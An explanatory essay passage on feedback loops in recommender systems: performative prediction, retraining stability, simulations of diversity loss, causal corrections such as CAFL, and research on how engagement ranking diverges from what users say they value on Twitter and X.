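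Random predictions need the fewest assumptions. The other two conditions require that the effects of the features and the prediction add together, and the second also depends on knowing how simple the direct relationship is. The records can't confirm this. A feed's cut-off resembles the third condition, because the last post to make the feed may score almost the same as the first to miss it. But comparing the two reveals the effect of being shown only for posts near the cut-off, not for those at the top.

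The researchers tested the theory on census records with simulated effects of prediction. When none of the conditions held, a model that used the old predictions as an input did worse under a new prediction rule than one that ignored them. When any one of the conditions held, the model that used the old predictions did about as well as a model trained on data from the new rule. Even a little noise in the predictions was enough to get this result. Errors grew as the new rule moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a live system gradually.

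They also assume that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else's outcome. On a social feed, people share what they see and creators respond to their audiences, so changing one user's predictions may affect that user differently than changing everyone's at once.

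## What happens when the model retrains on responses it prompted

A video service can place a new documentary near the top of the home screen, where 30 per cent of users watch it, or far down, where 5 per cent do. The service places it near the top only if its model predicts a watch rate of at least 20 per cent.

| First forecast | Position | Users who watch | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
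| 30% | High | 30% | 30% |
| 22% | High | 30% | 30% |
| 18% | Low | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | Low | 5% | 5% |

Forecasts of 30 per cent and 5 per cent both come true. Engineers who compared either one with the log would find no error, and retraining would not change the forecast. First guesses of 18 and 22 per cent, four percentage points apart, lead to a sixfold difference in audience.

The second new video in the earlier example had no impressions, so the log contained no data about it. The documentary has plenty of impressions, and its forecast is accurate for the position it occupies. A model that took position as an input could estimate a separate watch rate for each of the two positions, but only if the service had sometimes used both.

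### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists faced this problem before recommenders existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change what people did and so undermine itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows a forecast ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be higher. If R has no jumps, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

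The documentary's curve does jump, at 20 per cent, and happens to have two forecasts that come true. A curve that jumps in the other direction can have no such forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a 20 per cent or higher chance of a jam, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent, and otherwise use it freely, which raises the chance to 30 per cent. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 5 and 30 per cent, and it is wrong every time.

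### The retraining theorem

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues applied this idea to machine-learning models, which make a separate prediction for each person. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that deploying the model produces. D is called the distribution map. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ, as it would be for a weather forecast.

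Let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average loss, or penalty for error, on data from D. Each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest risk on the data that the last model produced:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ)).

A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged, because it already fits best the data produced by its own deployment.

For a simple case, suppose that a higher forecast earns an item a better position, so that

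outcome = 0.1 + 0.6 × prediction.

If the service first predicts 0.5, it observes a watch rate of 0.4 and adopts that as its next prediction. The next two rounds give 0.34 and 0.304, and the sequence approaches 0.25, where the prediction equals the watch rate it produces (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25). Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap. If the service starts at 0.1, its predictions rise towards the same value, through 0.16 and 0.196.

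The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says when retraining must settle down like this. It has three conditions:

- **Strong convexity (γ).** For any data the loss has a single lowest point, and it gets steeper at a rate of at least γ as the model moves away from that point.
- **Smoothness (β).** Moving a data point by a distance *d* changes the gradient of the loss, its slope with respect to the parameters, by at most βd.
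- **Sensitivity (ε).** Two models a distance *d* apart produce data distributions at most εd apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which the data in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point. After *k* rounds, the distance to it is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.6, which gives the factor of 0.6 per round.

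The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that the company might deploy. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining would produce from each.

1. If θ and φ are a distance *d* apart, sensitivity keeps their data within εd of each other.
2. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so its average gradient there is zero. By smoothness, its average gradient on θ's data is at most βεd.
3. Let *r* be the distance between G(φ) and G(θ). Since G(θ) is the best fit to θ's data, strong convexity makes the gradient of G(φ) on those data at least γr.
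4. Therefore γr ≤ βεd, or r ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one stable point and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

If users react more strongly to predictions, retraining can move the model away from the stable point. When outcome = 1.2 × prediction − 0.05, a prediction of 0.25 is still stable, but retraining from 0.30 gives 0.31, 0.322 and 0.336, while retraining from 0.20 gives 0.19, 0.178 and 0.164. Small initial errors grow until the watch rate reaches a limit. The documentary example doesn't meet the sensitivity condition for any finite ε, because at 20 per cent a tiny change in the forecast moves the audience by 25 percentage points.

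Perdomo and colleagues also showed that dropping any of the three conditions removes the guarantee. The theorem does not cover the neural networks behind large feeds, whose losses are generally not convex, and feeds also have cut-offs like the documentary's. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been running, so it does not account for an audience that grows bored or acquires new tastes.

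### Why a stable model need not be the best one

Retraining may settle on a model that fits its own data well even though another model would do better once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), its risk on the data it would produce.

In the linear example, the stable prediction is 0.25. A quarter of users watch, so the average squared error is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the service predicted 0 instead, the item would get a worse position and 10 per cent of users would watch. The prediction would be too low, but its average squared error would be only 0.10, because a rare response is easy to predict. The optimal prediction in this example is therefore 0, although the next round of retraining would replace it.

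An engineer can't see this in the existing log. On data collected while the prediction was 0.25, a prediction of 0 has an error of 0.25, which is worse than the current model's. The improvement appears only after deployment, because the new prediction changes what people watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning. An engineer can check stability by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does any better, but checking optimality requires knowing what data other models would have produced.

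"Optimal" here means only that the chosen loss is as small as possible. The documentary's forecast of 5 per cent has a squared error of 0.0475, against 0.21 for the forecast of 30 per cent, so by this standard the service should hide the documentary. A manager who wanted viewers would want it shown, and would have to write a loss that counted viewers.

### Five kinds of loop

The documentary's position affects both how many people watch it and which responses the next model trains on. These are separate loops in a 2023 classification by Nicolò Pagan and colleagues, which sorts feedback loops by the part of the system they affect. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) lists the five kinds and focuses on the last one below. The examples are invented.

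| Loop | What a recommendation affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is in the data | People who dislike the feed leave, and the log loses their tastes |
| Individual | The person | A user who keeps seeing cookery videos takes up cooking |
| Feature | What the system records about the person | One evening of cookery videos makes a user look like a keen cook |
| Outcome | The response | More people watch the documentary because it is at the top |
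| Machine-learning model | The cases the next model learns from | The log has no responses to items the service never showed |

The distinction affects which remedies work. Showing items at random or reweighting the log can fill gaps in the training data, but neither can bring back users who have left or restore the tastes of users whom the feed has already changed. Stoecker and colleagues add that the machine-learning loop can corrupt testing as well as training. If engineers judge a new model on responses to items the old model chose, a new model with the old one's blind spots will look accurate.

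### How exposure breeds popularity and sameness

Suppose two videos, A and B, each have a 10 per cent chance of being watched when shown. By luck, A has 12 views so far and B has 8. If the service divides the next 100 impressions in proportion to past views, A gets 60 impressions and 6 views, and B gets 40 impressions and 4 views. The totals are now 18 and 12, so A keeps the 60 per cent share it got by luck. If the service instead gives all 100 impressions in each round to the leader, A's share rises to 73 per cent after one round and 80 per cent after two.

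A system that compared watch rates instead of totals would rate the two videos equally, provided it kept showing both. Comparing totals hurts new items most, because they start with no views. But a growing lead is not always a mistake. Stoecker and colleagues point out that a loop can also bring a good item to more people, and that it is hard to tell popularity earned by quality from popularity the system created.

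Feedback loops can also make users look more alike than they are. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of one user who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. It then recommends more dramas, gets more high ratings, and treats the two users as having the same taste, even though all their ratings are honest. If it occasionally recommended science fiction to both, it would soon detect the difference, since only one of them would like it.

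### Simulations of repeated retraining

Researchers have studied these effects mostly in simulations, because few outsiders can retrain a live recommender for two years and observe the results. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated users whose choices fed back into the recommender's training data. They found that the loop made users behave more alike and could leave them worse off. In 2019, Ray Jiang and colleagues modelled users whose interests drift, and described how a loop can become "degenerate", narrowing what people see. Their result depends on an assumption about how tastes change, but a system can reach the mistaken conclusion about the two drama fans even if their tastes stay the same.

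More recent simulations use purchase records and retrain every month. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the Amazon histories of 2,191 people, who had made about a million purchases in 1,561 product categories. After a six-month starting period, they simulated 24 months of shopping. The number of purchases each day matched the real data, but the simulation chose what people bought:

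1. With probability η, the adoption rate, the shopper picks from a list of 20 recommendations, favouring those with higher scores.
2. Otherwise the shopper chooses independently from a set that is 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent the shopper's own usual purchases, and 20 per cent random items that are new to the shopper.
3. At the end of each month, the system retrains on the recent purchases, including those it prompted.

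They ran this with several recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 1. At the end they compared individual diversity (how evenly each person's purchases were spread) with collective diversity (how evenly everyone's combined purchases were spread over the whole range). The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose four people each buy two packets of their favourite biscuit, and each has a different favourite. If a recommender persuades them all to buy one packet of each of the two bestsellers, each person buys two kinds instead of one, but the shop sells only two kinds instead of four.

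Barlacchi and colleagues measured both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally and approaches 1 when they concentrate on a few items. The table compares full adoption with none for the two systems that differed most, LightGCN and NeuMF. LightGCN treats purchases as links in a network, and NeuMF is a neural network that had the best predictive accuracy.

| System | Individual Gini | Collective Gini | Similarity between shoppers |
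|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | −11% | +28% | +110% |
| NeuMF | −35% | Almost unchanged | −33% |

Most of the other systems, like LightGCN, spread each person's purchases more evenly while concentrating the total. The shoppers who bought least hardly changed. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so everyone effectively got the same bestseller list, which would explain why their baskets became alike. NeuMF shows that retraining doesn't necessarily cause homogenisation.

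Full adoption is an extreme assumption, since only about 30 per cent of product visits in the Amazon browsing records described earlier came through recommendations. The results for individuals also depend on the model of independent choice, in which people return to their usual purchases. A shopper who switches from those usual purchases to a list of 20 recommendations may spread their purchases more evenly for that reason alone.

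### Does diversity fall over time?

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with eight recommenders and two smaller samples: 1,021 Amazon shoppers with 1,448 items, and 366 users of the music service Last.fm with 9,254 artists. As the adoption rate rose, total demand became more concentrated and users became more alike, mainly in shopping. Individual diversity changed only slightly in shopping but rose sharply in music.

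On Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient under the SpectralCF system was 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. The similarity between shoppers more than doubled under three systems. In one comparison, coffee sold 36 per cent more with SpectralCF at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86 per cent less. On Last.fm, the similarity between listeners rose by at most 15 per cent. Music at the top of the chart gained plays mainly because existing listeners replayed it, and it gained almost no new listeners.

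The three Amazon systems with the strongest concentration, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, also had the lowest item coverage (the share of items a system recommends) before the simulation began. SpectralCF covered 1.7 per cent, or about 25 of the 1,448 items, whereas the five others covered at least 39 per cent. Much of the concentration may therefore come from users following a narrow recommender, whether or not it retrains. Running the same recommender without retraining would help to separate the two effects, but the simulations compare adoption rates instead.

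Barlacchi and colleagues' main conclusion is that the feedback loop reduces the diversity of individuals' consumption over time. At a single adoption rate, individual diversity keeps falling from month to month. Comparing only the final results across adoption rates suggests that recommendations increase individual diversity, but they conclude that this gain is illusory.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Individual diversity fell along similar paths at every adoption rate, including zero. The recommender can't narrow people's choices when nobody follows its recommendations. The decline could come from the simulated shoppers' own habits, or from the measure itself, which appears to use each person's whole history. For example, someone who buys tea 70 per cent of the time and coffee otherwise might begin with one of each, for a Gini coefficient of 0. After ten purchases,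 seven of tea and three of coffee, the coefficient is 0.2, although the person's habits have not changed.

The individual measure also ignores how many different things a person buys, because it covers only the items already in that person's history. Someone who buys two products five times each scores 0, the most diverse score possible. Someone who buys one product six times and four others once each scores 0.4, despite having tried more products. Barlacchi and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their music results. They attribute SpectralCF's improvement to listeners redistributing their attention among artists they already played, not to exploration.

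The finding that recommendations can concentrate total demand is more robust, because it appears in both Amazon simulations and with most of the systems. The size of the effect depends heavily on the recommender and the kind of product.

### Evidence from live services

A randomised field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar on a retail website is also consistent with the simulations on this point. Barlacchi and colleagues report that collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose, increased the diversity of individual purchases but reduced collective diversity. The experiment is better evidence about real shoppers than any simulation, but it shows the effect of having recommendations, not of retraining on them.

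Other evidence from live systems is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite two Spotify studies from 2020, one of them a field experiment, as signs that recommendations can narrow what a person listens to. On YouTube, the propensity correction described earlier spread recommendations over more videos, which suggests that ordinary training on the log had concentrated them on fewer. Either a feedback loop or new habits could explain the lasting changes after the celebrities' bedtime reminders.

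None of this evidence isolates the effect of many rounds of retraining on a live service. To do that, a company would have to run separate recommenders for two groups of users and keep them apart for months, with one learning from responses to its own recommendations and the other from a comparable log without that influence.

### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

A simulation makes the comparison possible. Krauth and colleagues define the effect of feedback as the difference in performance between a system that trains on responses to its own recommendations and an otherwise identical system that trains on responses to random items. Both may use their predictions to recommend items, but the second never trains on the responses to those recommendations. This separates the effect of the feedback loop from the quirks of a particular model. The Amazon simulations don't separate the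 two.

They then propose a correction called the causal adjustment for feedback loops, or CAFL. It starts from the following sequence:

preferences → early ratings → fitted model → later recommendations.

Preferences also affect later ratings directly, so they influence both what the system shows and how the user rates it. Training on the pooled log does not account for this common cause. But early ratings can influence later recommendations only through the fitted model, which the company knows. Among cases where the model's estimates were the same, the remaining variation in what the system showed is unrelated to the user's preferences.

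The adjustment therefore weights each response by the inverse of its propensity, calculated from the model in use at the time. Earlier methods for correcting a single log often estimated propensities from facts about the user, such as age, whereas CAFL uses the system's own predictions from the previous round.

Plain weighting fails if the service never recommends the same item to a user twice, because an item that has already appeared has a propensity of zero from then on. Krauth and colleagues handle this by borrowing the response from the round when it did appear. For a service that makes one recommendation per round, the weight is

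W = N/(N − s) · [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) · 1/p],

where N is the number of possible pairs of user and item, *s* is the round in which the system recommended this pair, *t* is the current round, and *p* is the probability with which the system chose the pair.

Suppose there are ten pairs, the system has completed four rounds, and we want the weight for the response from round 2, when nine pairs were still available. If the system chose at random, *p* was 1/9 and the weight is 10. If *p* was 0.5, the weight falls to 4.2, and if *p* was 0.05, it rises to 19.2. Under purely random choice, every response gets the same weight, as it should.

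The proof that this removes the bias relies on several assumptions. Recommending an item to one user must not affect anyone else's response in the same round, or that user's response to other items. A user's response to an item must not depend on when the system recommends it. And every user-item pair must have had some chance of being recommended in at least one round. Krauth and colleagues present the method as a way to break loops without recommending at random, but this last assumption still requires some randomness, so a service that always shows the highest-scoring items doesn't satisfy it.

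The method also assumes that past behaviour affects new recommendations only through the fitted model. If another team's filter or an editor's choices also respond to users' behaviour, the weights will be wrong, for the same reason that dropping a feature made the model wrong in the example of the comedian's special. Krauth and colleagues say that their method can handle preferences that change over time if the model includes time. But their diagram has no arrow from recommendations to preferences, so the method addresses how recommendations shape the data the system learns from without accounting for any effect they have on users' preferences.

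They tested CAFL in two simulated settings. One recreated Chaney's simulation, and the other based its users and films on ratings from the MovieLens website. In each, they compared the same standard recommender when it retrained in the usual way, when it used CAFL, and when it trained on random items. They ran each test ten times and measured accuracy on random user-item pairs that the system could not recommend, which kept the test free of the bias under study.

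CAFL predicted ratings better than ordinary retraining. Where the loop made users' choices more alike, CAFL reduced the effect, and otherwise it behaved much like the version trained on random data. It also outperformed an earlier method that weighted items by their overall chance of being observed. These results are encouraging for a method that only changes the weights in training, but the simulations used exact propensities, and YouTube's engineers could not record theirs.

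### How rarely researchers test remedies over repeated rounds

Most proposed remedies have had an easier test than that. Stoecker and colleagues looked for studies that proposed a way to reduce bias in a feedback loop and tested it while the model kept updating, either in a simulation or on live users. Among 347 records they found 24 such studies, 22 of them on recommenders. These figures don't show what share of remedies get such a test, because many of the other records had nothing to do with feedback loops or proposed no remedy. An earlier survey that they cite is a better guide. It found that 115 of 127 studies on popularity bias (about 91 per cent) had evaluated their methods offline without updating the model.

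Fourteen of the 24 studies used only simulations, seven used only live A/B tests, and three used both. Thirteen measured only performance, such as click rates or ranking accuracy, so they could report success without showing that the bias had shrunk. The field also lacks a shared simulator and common measures, so it is hard to tell which remedies work better.

Testing a remedy over several rounds can change whether it appears to work. In a 2022 study cited by Stoecker and colleagues, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends new connections on a social network. Measures that made its recommendations fairer at first could fail to keep bias down in the long run. A live A/B test may miss this failure if it ends after two weeks or if both versions train on the same log.

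## Why engagement can diverge from what users want

A company could remove every bias described so far and still optimise the wrong thing. It might know exactly how many people watch the quarrel clip from the earlier example without knowing that most of them don't find it worthwhile afterwards. Watching is only a measurable proxy for whether viewers find a clip worthwhile, which the company can't observe directly.

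A man watches clips of quarrels until one in the morning. The log records his behaviour, which is that he played forty clips and watched most of them to the end. His satisfaction at the time depends on whether he enjoyed them. His later endorsement depends on whether, the next day, he is glad he spent the evening that way or wishes he hadn't. Over the following year, the habit may affect his long-term welfare through his sleep, work and friendships.

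None of these is simply his "real interest". His behaviour depends on what the service offered and how easy it was to carry on. His enjoyment was real, but he might have traded it for a night's sleep. His verdict the next day may partly reflect tiredness, or what he thinks a serious person ought to say about celebrity gossip. His long-term welfare doesn't settle the question either, because too much else happens in a year to credit or blame a feed for it, and he might reasonably choose some fun at a cost to his health.

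### Clicks, enjoyment and time well spent

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) measured several of these things separately. The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two recommenders, one for each kind of preference. Another 6,488 people then reacted to 42 of the articles, and each received one of the remaining ten. The "actual" recommender chose the article for one group, the "ideal" recommender chose it for another, and a third group got a random article.

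Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one instead. Whatever they chose, they then read and rated the recommended article, so the ratings include those of people who had turned it down. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders picked different articles. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
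| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "actual" recommender does better on clicks and when readers are asked whether they enjoyed themselves, but the other does better when they are asked whether their time was well spent. Replacing clicks with a survey therefore doesn't settle which recommender is better, because the result depends on the survey question.

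The participants answered soon after reading a single article, so their answers about being "better off" are immediate judgements and don't measure welfare. The "ideal" recommender, for example, was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. People can feel better off after reading the finance tips even if they never save any money.

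### A model of a user in two minds

People can keep choosing things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right that the guest loved it.

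Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". The names come from psychology, but the model needs only the conflict between the two. A session works like this:

1. The user views an item. With probability *p* it appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight on to the next item without making a decision.
2. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay.
3. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing.
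4. Every item also costs *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". System 2 remains interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. The average session length T and the user's average net benefit S are therefore

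T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates system 1's behaviour and doesn't open the app if S would be negative.

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
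|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the user quits. A platform that tracked only session length would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing.

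A user might also consume 14 items because moreishness is zero and the content holds system 2's interest for that long, in which case the net benefit is 7 instead of 1. The platform can't use session length to distinguish the two cases, because it is the same in both. An A/B test doesn't help either, since it would correctly measure a rise from 10 items to 14 in each case.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since the content that grips system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. Suppose the average value of an item is 1.5 + 0.4p, with W and q as before. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from 10 items to 11 and increases the benefit from 5 to 6. After that, the benefit falls while the sessions keep getting longer. The longest sessions the user will tolerate last about 18.6 items and again bring no benefit. In general, if each unit of moreishness adds α to the value of an item,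 more of it helps the user only while

α/(1 − q) > W/(1 − p)².

The left side is the extra value over all the items that system 2 wants. The right side is the loss from the extra items it doesn't want. This loss grows rapidly as *p* approaches 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make users happy, so their results don't depend on greed. The problem arises because the platform treats behaviour as proof of preference. The researchers also treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a moral choice as much as a psychological one. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification could reject that choice.

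The model also optimistically assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. Suppose the moreishness is 0.9 but the user thinks it is 0.5. She expects a benefit of 4 and gets a loss of 4. If she never learns from this, she'll keep coming back, and even her return visits will look like approval.

### When a click counts the same for everyone

Engagement can mislead even when users have no inner conflict, because a click counts the same whether the user is mildly pleased or delighted. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a service that shows two items at a time. Users can take either item or do something else instead. The appeal of each option varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and users choose whichever appeals to them most at that moment.

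Items are either popular or niche. In one version, a popular item is worth 1 on average to every user. A niche item might be worth 999 to one user in a thousand and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero. Doing something else is also worth zero on average.

When the service shows two popular items, users choose one of them 84 per cent of the time. When it replaces one with a niche item, most users choose something only 76 per cent of the time. The one user in a thousand who is a fan of the niche item chooses something practically every time, but this adds at most 16 percentage points of engagement for that user. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a service that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item, so it never finds out who the fans are.

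Their alternative begins by showing everyone one popular item and one niche item. It switches to two popular items as soon as a user's choices make them look less likely to be a fan than before. About 91 per cent of non-fans leave the trial after one round. The table compares this policy with maximising engagement when fans are extremely rare. The discount factor is the weight the service puts on the next interaction relative to the present one, so a higher value means a more patient service.

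| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service gives up almost no engagement, and it never has to measure value directly. But the 53.7 per cent gain is an average, and it goes entirely to the fans, while everyone else loses slightly during the trial. The average rises so much because the fans, a tiny group, benefit enormously in the model. The size of the gain therefore depends on the assumption that one person can enjoy a film a thousand times as much as another.

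Besbes and colleagues also ran calculations in which tastes varied more smoothly and the service didn't know their distribution in advance. Exploration again reduced engagement only slightly and brought users much more value when few people liked the niche items. But the model still has only one niche. A real service has thousands, and testing them all on every user would reduce engagement far more.

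### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested for such a gap on Twitter. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid research tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They used this reverse-chronological feed as the comparison because it reflects whom people choose to follow, without ranking by predicted engagement.

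Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged the leaning and any hostility towards political opponents, and reported how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings usually vary.

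| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. It left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Readers felt a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets.

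Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised engagement in a seven-week randomised experiment in 2023. Judged by their behaviour, users prefer the algorithm, but those surveyed by Milli and colleagues preferred it only slightly, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed.

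On average, the participants said they wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in a plain list of recent tweets. This weakens the defence that the algorithm picks angry political tweets because people want them, although some people may. The evidence is limited because it covers only ten tweets per feed at one moment. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43).

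Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the participant's political opponents. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore become more of an echo chamber.

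That result depends on the small pool of about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which engagement-based ranking had picked. The pool may not have included a civil argument from the other side, even for someone who would have welcomed one. How ties were broken also mattered, because a three-point score produces many of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side didn't rise.

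### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at people's general values instead of their opinions about particular posts. It studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The team then used a language model they had trained on human judgements to estimate which values each post expressed.

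To estimate amplification, the researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts and tested which values made a post more likely to reach "For You". A positive coefficient means the algorithm amplified posts expressing that value. The coefficient was 0.023 for obeying rules, 0.017 for tradition, −0.003 for preserving nature and −0.012 for caring.

They then compared each person's ranking of the values with this one, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. If these four values were the whole list, someone who ranked caring first, then nature, tradition and rules would score −1, and someone with the reverse order would score 1.

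Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with users' own values, so people mostly follow accounts that express what they care about. The algorithm's amplification had an average correlation of −0.150 with users' values (95 per cent confidence interval from −0.169 to −0.132), so it tended to promote values they cared less about. Users didn't notice the full extent of this. When asked which values the algorithm promoted, both Democrats and Republicans gave answers that correlated slightly positively with their own.

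| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The partisan difference appeared again in a preregistered replication, but the slight misalignment for Republicans became a slight alignment. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* describes the content as "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is close to zero and may have the opposite sign.

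A negative correlation also doesn't show that people disliked the posts. Someone who ranks security low among her values may still want to read about a war. She might score badly on this measure but, like the participants in the Twitter audit, slightly prefer the algorithm's choices overall. The coefficients also seem to describe what the algorithm promotes across many users. If so, the study compares a person's values with a general tendency, not with her own feed.

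Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts to argue. X gives replies a high weight, so when people argue, the feed learns to show them more posts to argue with, which draws more replies. The researchers think this loop is stronger for Democrats because their replies more often go to posts that clash with their values.

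Replies could contribute more to ranking scores than likes, even though they made up only 6.8 per cent of the likes, reposts and replies in the study. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. If predictions match the frequencies in the study, every hundred responses would add about 92 points to the ranking scores through replies and at most 47 through likes.

However, the researchers measured the values in the feed and in people's replies, not the effect of one on the other. The feeds date from autumn 2024, and X may have changed its weights since the 2023 release. The data on participants' own behaviour also include only 961 labelled responses from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of these were replies, the finding is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally. X could do this by randomly varying the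 weight on replies across users and checking whether the values in their feeds change.

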